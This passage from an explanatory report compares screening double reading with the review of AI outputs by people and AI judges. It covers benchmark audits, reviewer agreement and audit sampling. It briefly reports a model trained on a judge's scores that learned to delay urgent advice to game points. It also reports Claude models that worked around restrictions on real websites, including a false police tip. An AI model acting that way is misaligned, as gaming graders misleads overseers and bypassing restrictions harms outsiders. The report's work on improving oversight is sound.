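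Results also vary widely with the instructions and the model. In an audit of tools that write clinical notes, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers. Given the same one-sentence request to review the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in them, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Newer models will probably score differently, which is a reason for a team to test the exact model and instructions it intends to use.

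### Errors that the judge shares with the model

A judge may have the same blind spots as the model whose outputs it grades, much as two readers with the same training miss the same cancers. Judges also tend to favour outputs from their own model family. Choosing a judge from another family addresses that preference, but models from different families still share some errors. In the evaluation of advice on children's care, judges agreed with one another more than with physicians, and panels of models were no closer to the physicians than the best single judge was. Agreement among three judges is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if they erred independently.

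Training can make the overlap worse. If a developer trains a model on a judge's scores, or keeps whichever version scores highest, errors that the judge misses can survive and spread. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a model trained on a scoring list for medical consultations. It learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to recover the points with extra advice. By inference, a developer should not rely on the judge it used in training as the first tier of safety review, because the model may have learned to fail in ways that judge does not penalize.

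### Escalating on the judge's own doubt

Many pipelines send a case to a person when an AI judge's confidence is low. This works for borderline cases, but, as Abou Mrad and colleagues put it, "a judge cannot refer failures it does not recognize". Referrals based on a first human reader's doubt have the same limit, but an AI judge can repeat one confident mistake across thousands of outputs.

Zubeldia and colleagues' own grading system shows how a reassuringly low reversal rate under this kind of escalation can miss confident mistakes. Three models ruled on whether each AI review had found a planted error, and were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 rulings. When the panel was split or unsure, one model ruled again with the full paper in front of it. This happened in 34.9% of cases, mostly because of low confidence, and reversed 2.7% of all rulings. The other 65% were not ruled on again, so the reversal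 rate leaves out any mistakes the panel made unanimously and with confidence. The model that gave the second ruling was also on the panel. The researchers compared the system with a human annotator on only one paper.

A judge's stated risk level may not match its own scores. Meng (2026), in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, tested a digital receptionist at a financial institution with 27 questions, each in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. The judge labelled some answers "excellent" despite their low scores. A rule that sent people only the answers with risky-sounding labels would have missed them. Meng also sent a question for review when the scores for its answers in the three languages differed by at least 3 points out of 24, which picked out five questions. The pilot was small, but comparing scores across languages doesn't require the judge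 to report uncertainty.

Teams can add other triggers of this kind, such as a user's complaint or an agent's use of a password, alongside the random sample of cleared cases described earlier.

### Choosing a position for a model judge

An invented example shows how much the AI judge's position matters. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are severe failures. The judge flags 80% of the failures and 5% of the harmless outputs. Each human reviewer catches 70% of the failures, and the judge and the reviewers err independently. One flag from a person triggers a full investigation.

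| Design | Severe failures caught | Human readings |
|---|---|---|
| Two people read everything, without a judge | 91% | 20,000 |
| One person reads only what the judge flags | 56% | 575 |
| One person reads everything, and a second reads what the judge flags | 87% | 10,575 |
| One person reads everything, and the team investigates everything the judge flags | 94% | 10,000 |
| As above, but an arbitrator dismisses half of the correct flags that only the judge raised | 82% | 10,000, plus about 500 arbitrations |

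Using the judge as a filter saves nearly all the reading but catches fewer failures than one person reading everything. Filtering may be the only practical choice for millions of outputs. For a few thousand high-risk agent sessions, a team could have one person read everything and use the judge as a check.

When the judge and the reviewers make the same errors, the filter works better and the design that investigates every flag works worse. If the judge flagged every failure that the reviewers would have caught, and a few more, the filter would catch 70% of failures instead of 56%, because it would no longer discard cases that a person would have recognised. The design that investigates every flag would catch only 80% instead of 94%. A judge that closely imitates the reviewers therefore makes a better filter, but one that checks cases they have cleared should differ from them as much as possible.

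## How people review AI outputs today and what review has missed

Developers and researchers who review AI outputs mostly use the same rules as breast screening, though seldom under the same names. A review can fail because nobody looked at the case, because reviewers looked and cleared it, because someone with more authority dismissed a correct flag, or because the review came too late. A second reviewer helps with only some of these failures, so a team needs to know which one happened. Most of the detailed evidence comes from evaluation, because benchmark makers often publish their data, while companies rarely publish their users' conversations.

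### Coding tasks that three reviewers cleared

SWE-bench is a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, in which a model has to fix real faults in open-source software and automatic tests check whether each fix works. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, because a bad task can make a capable model look incapable (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then separately scored each task from 0 to 3 for how vague its description was and for how likely its tests were to reject a valid fix. A score of 2 or 3 counted as severe.

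OpenAI kept the most severe of the three scores, so one developer's objection was enough to remove a task. This is the either rule extended to three reviewers, and it removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI accepted that some of the removed tasks were probably sound, because it could do without them. About 539 tasks remained, and 500 of them became SWE-bench Verified.

The research group Epoch AI later estimated that 5–10% of the 500 tasks were still flawed, which turned out to be too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. Even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, that is 16%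 of the benchmark.

All three original reviewers missed the flaws in those 82 tasks, since a severe score from any one of them would have removed the task. Even if all of the roughly 1,160 removed tasks were flawed, the first review's sensitivity was at most 93% (1,160 of at least 1,242 flawed tasks). If half of the removed tasks were sound, it was at most 88%. Flawed tasks were very common in this queue, so these figures are weak evidence of how well three reviewers would catch rare failures.

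The most common flaw was a test that required a detail the description never mentioned. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. To notice this, a reviewer has to imagine valid fixes that the test would reject. By 2026 OpenAI had a record of a strong model's real attempts at the tasks and used it to choose which tasks to review again. Teams that review agents could make the same choice using later evidence, such as complaints or repeated errors on one kind of task.

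OpenAI also found that some of the answers had been in the models' training data, which people could not have discovered by reading the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on release notes that described the required change. The reviewers had checked whether the tasks were fair, not whether the models had already seen the solutions.

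### A second benchmark, with a filter in front

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one as well in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives the stages of the audit:

| Stage | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Software that examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts | 286 of 731 tasks flagged |
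| Agent review of the 286 | AI agents that could run the code, then a researcher who made the final judgment | 200 tasks broken |
| Human review of the 286 | Five engineers per task, with disagreements and doubtful cases going to further review | 249 tasks broken |

The engineers formed their own judgment before they saw the software's analysis, which the evidence on blinding supports. They also found more broken tasks than the agent review did. The largest difference was in tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review did so for 4.1%. A lax test is missing a check it needs, and AI judges of clinical notes also had trouble noticing what was missing.

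Neither group looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared, so if the engineers were right, at least 249 tasks are broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, yet the best models had passed 80.3% of all tasks. If that estimate is right, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if they passed every sound one. Flaws that reviewers miss can evidently raise a model's score as well as lower it.

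### Expert review without time to check

Expert reviewers can still miss errors if they have too little time to check. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions that went through two rounds of expert review. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse pointed to the review instructions, which did not require reviewers to verify a question's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes.

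*HLE-Verified* (2026), a later re-check, fits that explanation. It examined each question's wording, answer and rationale separately. Among the questions that did not pass its first stage, answers were invalid or uncertain much more often than the wording was, and rationales more often still. An expert can judge whether a question is clear by reading it, but has to work through the problem to know whether the answer is right. Similarly, a reviewer can see in a minute that an agent's report is plausible, but may need an hour to find out whether it is true.

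### What small audits can and cannot find

Few research groups can pay five or six experts to read every item, so many check a sample. For *MisleadQA* (2026), a benchmark that gives models misleading context, six members of the research group audited 150 items, with two reviews of each. One objection was enough to fail an item, which amounts to the either rule. One item failed, and only one of its two reviewers had objected, so the both rule would have passed all 150.

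The resulting error rate of 0.67% comes from one failure in 150, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3.7%, even if the reviewers missed nothing. They assumed the facts in the source material were correct and checked only whether the new texts followed the intended design.

In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), three reviewers separately judged a random sample of 400 pairs of test cases out of 6,913, then discussed their disagreements to reach consensus, recording their reasons. Each reviewer judged without seeing the expected answer, the models' judgments or the other reviewers' answers, and learned the intended change to the case only after making a first judgment. This blinding was unusually thorough, but these reviewers also assumed that the original labels were right, so the audit could miss a wrong label.

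Some audits give most items only one reader. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), two oncologists checked an automatic scorer's verdicts on AI advice about cancer care. Each reviewed 125 items, including 25 that both reviewed, so 200 of the 225 items had a single reader. The shared items can be used to estimate how often the two agree, but a second reading could catch errors only in those 25.

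The oncologists also saw the scorer's verdict and had to decide whether it was appropriate. This let two people cover 69 types of cancer without being specialists in each. But the experiment with pathologists suggests that seeing a first opinion can lead a reviewer away from a correct judgment.

### When a third reviewer decides nearly everything

Reviewers disagreed about most of the texts in *AEGIX PULSE* (Zhao, Chen and Chen, 2026), a study of software that writes social-media posts for brands, although arbitration assumes that disagreements are exceptions. Two reviewers judged 144 records, containing 240 texts, without knowing which version of the software had produced them. Their scores on five-point scales differed by two points or more 129 times, and they disagreed 120 times about whether a text had broken a rule. A third reviewer, who did not see the earlier scores, judged 201 of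 the 240 texts (84%).

The two reviewers agreed no more than chance would predict (a weighted kappa of 0) on both main measures, which were how well a text fitted the task and how well it fitted the brand. The third reviewer therefore became the main reviewer, so the final results depend heavily on one person's reading of the rules. After arbitration, 63 of the 240 texts (26%) contained at least one factual or rule violation, but a different third reviewer could have produced a very different number. For comparison, readers disagreed about 6.4% of women at first screens in England.

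The researchers plan to write clearer scoring criteria and train their reviewers together. A team with a similar rate of disagreement should do the same before hiring an arbitrator, because adding a third reviewer doesn't fix instructions that two careful people interpret differently.

Researchers can also report how often reviewers disagreed before anyone settled the disputes. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied AI support for lung-cancer treatment. Two physicians separately rated 40 AI-written reports, each against six clinical requirements, and agreed on 78% of the 240 ratings. Arbitration covers only disagreements, so it doesn't catch errors that both reviewers miss. A team with a similar list of requirements could therefore send every safety requirement to a third reviewer, even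 when the first two agree.

In another part of the study, two physicians rated 48 invented scenarios without a third to settle their disagreements. They gave the same overall classification 94% of the time, but agreed on only 67% of the 288 individual requirements. Similarly, two reviewers who both mark a transcript "needs work" may have different concerns, and the team will know this only if it records their reasons.

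The same study shows how much the rule for combining reviewers' judgments can change a reported failure rate. Two thoracic surgeons separately judged 120 treatment strategies, some by physicians and some by AI. One accepted 74 and the other 81, including 71 that both accepted. The failure rate is 41% (49 of 120) if one objection is enough to reject a strategy, but 30% (36 of 120) if both surgeons must object.

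Reviewers can also judge an AI output piece by piece. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI-written reviews of 82 scientific papers. They first decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they decided whether it mattered, and if it mattered, whether it had enough evidence behind it. Stopping at the first failed stage saves effort, but the work still took 469 hours, or nine and a half minutes per criticism.

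Their results also bear on who should be the second reviewer. Two AI reviewers' criticisms of the same paper overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were problems that no person had raised. The first AI reviewer added to a human panel may therefore contribute more new criticisms than a second or third AI reviewer would. The low overlap between people does not show that two people would rarely miss the same fatal flaw, because a paper has many things to criticise and each reviewer lists only a few.

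### Reviewers who can stop the work

The audits described so far took place after a model had finished. In other designs, people decide whether an AI system may continue. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a system that carries out social-science studies. In one version, a person chose the research question, reviewed the method and decided whether the result was fit to publish. That version also used fixed code to handle the data and statistics, which the other version left to the language model.

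Three independent experts judged the results of 200 runs and found critical failures in 16% of runs with these controls and 72% of those without. The comparison does not separate the effect of the human decisions from that of the fixed code, but another 80 runs suggest that both contributed. In 35% of the runs with controls, the experts still did not find the method credible as a basis for causal claims.

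A human reviewer's decision can stop an action only if the system enforces it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review from an effective gate. In an advisory review, the reviewer can record a rejection, but the agent can still go ahead. An effective gate connects the verdict to the software that carries out the action, so a rejection stops it. A team can find out which one it has by rejecting a harmless test action and checking whether the agent performs it anyway.

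### A flag that reached the top and stopped

OpenAI has described in outline how it oversees violent conversations. Its *Helping people when they need it most* says that conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others go to a small team trained on the company's usage policies, which can ban accounts. *Our commitment to community safety* says that OpenAI revokes access when it detects attempts to plan violence. In the last tier, the company notifies the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to a company statement quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

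In 2025 a case passed through all but the last of these tiers. The Decoder reports that an automated system flagged a ChatGPT user's descriptions of gun violence over several days and passed them to staff. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. Management decided not to, judging that the messages did not meet the threshold, and OpenAI banned the account in June 2025. In February 2026 the user, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026). OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

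OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since apologised for the decision. The company also said that its rules, which it had already changed, would now send such messages to the police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages*, 2026). Who made the decision, and why, is in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that the global affairs team, led by a political strategist, overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies the allegations. British Columbia has filed its own suit in California over the failure to warn (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

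The filter and the first reviewers worked as intended here, so more of either would not have helped. The process failed at the stage that corresponds to arbitration, where the people deciding had a strict threshold and little evidence. A chat log can show that someone writes about shootings, but it seldom shows whether that person owns a gun or has chosen a date, and a software company mostly can't investigate this the way the police can. The London arbitrators had a similar problem because they were looking again at the same mammograms.

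With a lower threshold, managers would also refer more harmless users to the police. Many people write about violence in fiction, in anger or out of curiosity, and a police visit is a much heavier burden than a second mammogram. The right threshold depends partly on the ratio of harmless cases to true failures, which the earlier rule for choosing between designs also uses. Here, the harmless cases are users who wrote similar things and harmed nobody, and one terrible case cannot show how many of them there are. A company could calculate part of the ratio by following up the cases its managers decided not to refer, as Norwegian researchers did with dismissed mammograms.

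Other cases may wait too long before anyone reads them. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it had to review. When flags arrive faster than people can read them, the order of review affects safety. If reviewers read the oldest flags first, a threat to act tonight waits behind a rude remark from last week.

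### Actions that came to light too late

A model can also do harm during its own evaluation. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

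In one case that July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) and The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (October 2026) covered the police response.

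Two months is far too long, but even a prompt review could not have stopped the tip from being sent. Irreversible actions like this one need a check beforehand, or a test environment that cannot reach the real site. People who read evaluation transcripts to score a model's answers may also not be told to look for side effects on outsiders. Mammography readers look for one disease, which suggests that a team should assign that search to a named reviewer instead of relying on the scorers to notice.

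Outsiders usually have to judge such monitoring from what the developer publishes. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, also saw unpublished evidence when it wrote its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models was low, as Anthropic had claimed, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on the safeguards. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

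METR's finding concerns the whole monitoring system. For each individual failure, the table shows where review failed and a change that might have helped. The changes in the last column are inferences, since nobody has tested them on these cases.

| Failure | Where review failed | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified | Three reviewers cleared them | Reopening tasks that strong models keep failing |
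| Any broken SWE-Bench Pro tasks among the 445 outside the audit | Nobody sampled them | A random sample of what the filter cleared |
| Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam | Experts cleared them without a full check | Time to work through each answer |
| The Tumbler Ridge conversations | Management dismissed the flag | A lower threshold for asking someone who could investigate |
| The false police tip | Detection came two months late | Approval before an agent submits anything to a real site |

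### Europe's two-person rule

The legal rule closest to double reading is Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act. It covers remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in camera footage to a list of wanted people. An organisation that uses such a system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the most likely uses, if they consider two checks disproportionate.

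The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the obligations for this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest. An organisation planning to use such a system should therefore check the date in the Act's current text.

In screening terms, this is the both rule, applied to cases that software has already flagged. It suits its purpose of protecting people from the consequences of a false match. Each additional check can only remove matches, so the rule cannot find a wanted person whom the software overlooked, and it will sometimes reject a correct match. If a developer used the same rule for severe AI failures, escalating a transcript only when two people confirmed the filter's flag, the developer would be more likely to miss failures.

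The Act requires separate verification, but it does not explicitly require the second person to be unaware of the first person's verdict. The recital explaining the rule suggests that automatically recording the two checks in the system's logs could be enough. Two recorded checks may still not be independent, as the hospital medication checks showed. Both people confirming a face match also start from the software's answer, so they may well make the same mistake if the two faces look alike.

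## Finding out what the pipeline misses

When people see only the cases a filter has flagged, as under Europe's two-person rule, they can count its false alarms but not its misses. In the opening example of 10,000 cases, investigators confirmed 80 failures among the 400 flagged cases. Sensitivity is 80% if the 9,600 cleared cases contain 20 failures and 29% if they contain 200, but the investigators' records would be the same in both situations.

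Checking a sample of cleared cases shows how much a pipeline misses only if the team accounts for the fraction it checked. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which doctors scan 500 patients. They biopsy 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. Verification bias inflates this figure, because the doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans but only a tenth of those with normal scans. Scaling up each group gives about 67 diseased patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans, so the scan detects about 57% of cases.

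The corrected figure can change a lot when it depends on only a few misses. If the doctors had found disease in one of those 40 patients rather than in five, corrected sensitivity would have been 87%, and if they had found none, it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% after finding no misses. A single missed case would have lowered that figure to about 70%.

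### How screening programmes find their misses

Screening programmes wait for missed cancers to appear, then re-examine the old images. Duijm, van der Veer and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis in women*, did this for 901,133 Dutch examinations from 1999 to 2019. Since 2011, the programme has matched its records with the national cancer registry and regional pathology laboratories. Before that, staff also relied on clues, such as a hospital asking for the mammograms of a woman the programme had not recalled.

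Radiologists then re-read the earlier mammograms and decided which cancers their colleagues should have caught. They found three kinds of delayed diagnosis:

| Kind of delay | Women |
|---|---|
| Readers missed the cancer, and the next screen found it | 992 |
| Readers missed the cancer, and it appeared between screens | 345 |
| Readers recalled the woman, but doctors took more than three months to confirm the cancer | 264 |

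A programme that looked only at interval cancers would have found about a fifth of these delays, though they were the most dangerous ones. Of the invasive tumours in that group, 59% were larger than 2 cm, compared with less than a quarter in either of the other groups. A full investigation can also miss a cancer that the readers had caught, as happened with the 264 women in the last row. Almost half of them had received only further imaging.

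Hindsight affects this kind of re-reading, because a tumour is easier to see once someone knows where it grew. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), three Norwegian radiologists who knew the location of each cancer reviewed 46 interval cancers. They classed 8 (17%) as clear misses and 19 (41%) as invisible at screening. The paper cites an earlier review in which the share of clear misses ranged from 4% to 40%, depending on the method. To reduce hindsight, the Polish audit in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* (Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski, 2023) added two decoy slides for every negative smear that had preceded a cervical cancer, and three pathologists judged the whole set independently.

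A new diagnosis can also prompt a search for earlier mistakes. At the University of Utah, a senior pathologist re-examined a patient's earlier prostate biopsies whenever a new one showed cancer. *Histopathologic Review of Previously Negative Prostatic Core Needle Biopsies* (Patel and Layfield, 2008) reports that over five years these reviews found two missed cancers among 87 patients whose earlier biopsies had not led to a cancer diagnosis.

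### Finding late failures in AI outputs

By inference, each of these methods has a counterpart in AI review:

| Screening method | AI counterpart | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Count interval cancers | Collect incident reports and user complaints | Harm that nobody noticed or traced to the model |
| Match records with a cancer registry | Match archived sessions with security logs and fraud reports | Harm that left no record there |
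| Re-read old images | Re-examine archived transcripts with better tools | Failures that the new tools also miss |
| Search a patient's earlier biopsies | Search for earlier sessions with the same user, model version or method | Kinds of failure that nobody has found yet |

All four require the team to keep transcripts, the model version and every reviewer's verdict long enough to trace a late complaint back to the original session. Privacy rules may limit how long the team can keep these records. The number of complaints is a poor measure of safety because it also depends on how many people use the model and how easily they can complain.

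A better tool can find old failures, but people still have to confirm them. Moshina and colleagues ran an AI model on the 46 old examinations, and it marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11. The radiologists thought only 10 of the 16 showed a clear or significant sign of cancer. All 46 examinations came from women with cancer, so these results don't show how many false flags the model would raise in a whole archive.

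### Auditing cleared cases

Incident reports and complaints arrive late and cover only some failures, so a team also needs to audit cleared cases. It should draw a random sample from everything the pipeline let through, including cases the automatic filter cleared without human review. The auditors should have more time and evidence than the original reviewers, and should not see the earlier verdicts. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend including cases on which an AI judge and the clinicians agreed, because both may have made the same error.

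Li, Sha and Chen (2026), in *TENSORBOUND*, used such an audit in a study of software faults. Language models screened 7,509 public reports for one family of faults and excluded 6,729 of them. Two people then separately judged a random 600 of the excluded reports, without seeing the models' decisions, and found four that described such faults. Scaling up gives

6,729 × 4 ÷ 600 ≈ 45 missed reports,

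with a 95% confidence interval from 14 to 111. Reviewers confirmed 264 of the reports that the models had kept, so the filter's sensitivity was about 85% (264 of 309), with an interval from 70% to 95%.

Of the reports the filter excluded, 99.3% were correctly excluded, but the filter still missed about 15% of the faults. Li and colleagues' target of at least 95% correct exclusions was too easy, because by their own estimates a filter that excluded every report would have been right about 96% of the time. An audit should therefore also report the estimated share of all failures that the pipeline missed, as Li and colleagues did.

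The reviewers checked the 600 reports in three random batches of 200 and found zero, three and one missed faults. A team that stopped after the first batch would have found no missed faults, and a team that drew only the second would have estimated about 100 missed reports.

Auditors also miss failures. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) reports that most American laboratories that re-examined their negative cervical smears estimated their own sensitivity at well above 95%, while large blinded studies found it to be around 80%. The main reason for the gap was that re-examination caught only 30% of the abnormal smears it covered, and none of the more serious ones.

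A team can correct for this by dividing the number of failures its auditors find by the auditors' sensitivity. If the auditors find four failures and catch half of those they see, the sample probably contained eight. The team can measure their sensitivity by planting known failures among the outputs they audit. *Technological advances*, a review of Welsh cervical screening, mentions at least two laboratories that slipped known positive slides into their re-screening. The corrected figure will still be too low if the real misses are harder to recognise than the planted ones.

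A random audit is better for estimating misses than for catching them. In Brazil, Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review*, compared three checks on 6,135 cervical smears:

| Check | Missed abnormal smears it found |
|---|---|
| Full second reading of a random 10% | 7 |
| Full second reading of smears chosen by clinical risk | 32 |
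| Rapid look at every smear before the full reading | 132 |

The rapid look took twice as long as the random audit. *Efficiency of rapid prescreening, 10% random review* (Tavares, 2007) also reports that the random audit found no high-grade lesions, the changes most likely to become cancer. But the paper gives the audit's sensitivity as 53.8%, which implies that the 10% sample contained 13 missed smears and the whole set about 130. Once corrected for its sensitivity, the audit therefore gave nearly the right total.

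Rapid looks can also miss a great deal. *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses* (Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues, 2008) reports that a 60-second look at all 3,067 negative smears at a São Paulo laboratory found five high-grade lesions, while a fuller reading of just 370 of those smears found four. If the 370 were typical, the whole set contained roughly 33 high-grade lesions, though allowing for chance, the number could be as low as nine. An AI team could have a model skim every cleared transcript to catch more failures, but it should estimate what remains from a careful reading of a random sample.

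### What a clean sample proves

When failures are rare, an audit will often find none. If a share p of the cleared cases are failures, the chance that n random cleared cases contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. So if auditors find no failures in n cases, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

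For 600 cases, the limit is 0.5%, or 1 in 200. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 5,000, and the pipeline has cleared 100,000 outputs, 20 of them severe failures. A sample of 600 would contain no failures 89% of the time, and the team could then conclude only that the 100,000 outputs probably include fewer than 500 failures. To show that the rate is below 1 in 5,000, the team would need to audit about 15,000 cases without finding a failure, or 30,000 if its auditors catch only half the failures they see.

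The rule of three also assumes that the cases are independent, and ten sessions from one user or ten answers to one prompt are not independent. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026), a test of AI code review, found no errors of one kind, and the rule gave an upper limit of about 2.1%. The researchers declined to present that as a limit on the true error rate because many of the claims they had checked came from the same few cases.

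*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a formula for how much such grouping reduces the information in a sample:

effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ, usually between 0 and 1, measures how alike their outcomes are. If 600 transcripts come in groups of ten and ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 109 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.5% to roughly 2.8%. The paper recommends a statistical model of the groups for the final limit, so this is only a guide. Sampling one session per user avoids part of the problem.

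Sampling more heavily from high-risk tasks makes an audit more likely to find a failure. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 cleared outputs come from high-risk tasks and include 15 of the 20 failures. A random sample of 600 outputs has an 11% chance of including a failure, while a stratified sample of 500 high-risk outputs and 100 others has an 80% chance.

The team then has to scale up the results for each group separately. If it finds two failures among the 500 high-risk outputs and none among the 100 others, it would estimate 20 failures in the high-risk group. Combining the samples and scaling up two failures in 600 would instead give 333 for the whole queue. The 100 other outputs show only that the failure rate in their group is below about 3%, which allows for as many as 2,850 failures. A stratified audit therefore finds more failures but gives less information about the tasks that looked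 safe, and the team should report the upper limit for each group.

### Why the reviewers' overlap is a poor shortcut

A method from ecology, capture-recapture, seems to offer an estimate of shared misses without any audit. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked. With two reviewers, the failures that both flag are like the marked fish caught again. If the reviewers err independently, the second one's ratio of catches to misses should be the same whether or not the first caught the failure. Therefore

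shared misses ≈ first only × second only ÷ both.

For the English first-screen counts, this gives 51 × 80 ÷ 687, or about 6 cancers. Follow-up found 461 cancers that neither reader had recalled. The whole group had only 172 interval cancers, so most of the 461 were found at the next screen.

Part of the gap comes from cancers that were invisible or had not yet developed, because two readers' verdicts on an image contain no information about those. The earlier estimate of about 92 visible cancers among the 461 assumed that one in five was visible. The Dutch re-reading supports that assumption, since radiologists judged that colleagues had missed 24% of the interval cancers and 21% of those found at the next screen. But even 92 is about 15 times the capture-recapture estimate.

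The rest of the gap is what we would expect if reviewers find the same failures hard to catch. In the earlier example of easy and hard failures, two similar reviewers would on average both catch 45 of 100 failures, each would catch 15 alone, and both would miss 25. The formula gives 15 × 15 ÷ 45, or 5, for the number both miss. Most of the failures that both reviewers catch are easy ones, so their large overlap gives little information about the hard ones.

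The formula can also overestimate how many failures both reviewers miss. In the earlier example of two reviewers with opposite strengths, both would catch 27 of 100 failures, each would catch 33 that the other missed, and both would miss 7. The formula gives about 40 instead of 7. A team that pairs a security engineer with a clinician could therefore get an estimate that is much too high.

Tests on real data point mainly to underestimates. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* tested several versions of the method on actual software inspections and found that they tended to underestimate the number of defects, especially with fewer than four inspectors. Small counts can make the result meaningless. In *Context Engineering* (2026), one review found 12 defects and the other found none, so a variant of the formula that avoids dividing by zero put the total at 12. That total implies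 that the two reviews together missed nothing, but it relies on a second review that found no defects.

The estimate is still useful as a minimum if the reviewers tend to miss the same cases. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives an invented example in which three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 scientific papers and human experts accept 120 of those. The overlaps imply that the reviewers missed at least 150 acceptable papers, so their sensitivity is at most 44%. It could be as low as 13%, and only a check of the other 800 papers could settle the figure. Auditing 192 of them should find at least 36 acceptable papers, while a fourth AI reviewer of the same kind would add at most 30. The fourth reviewer might cost less, but it would not show how many acceptable papers were still missing.

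### High agreement and shared misses

Teams often report how well their reviewers agree, usually with a statistic called Cohen's kappa. It compares the actual agreement, A, with the agreement E that would occur if each reviewer flagged cases at random but at their usual rate:

kappa = (A − E) ÷ (1 − E).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. At the English first screens, observed agreement was 93.6% and agreement expected by chance was 83.3%, which gives a kappa of 0.62.

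Kappa changes with prevalence even when the reviewers do not. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of failures and wrongly flag 5% of harmless cases, and err independently:

| | Half the cases are failures | 1% of cases are failures |
|---|---|---|
| Actual agreement | 79% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 51% | 89% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.10 |

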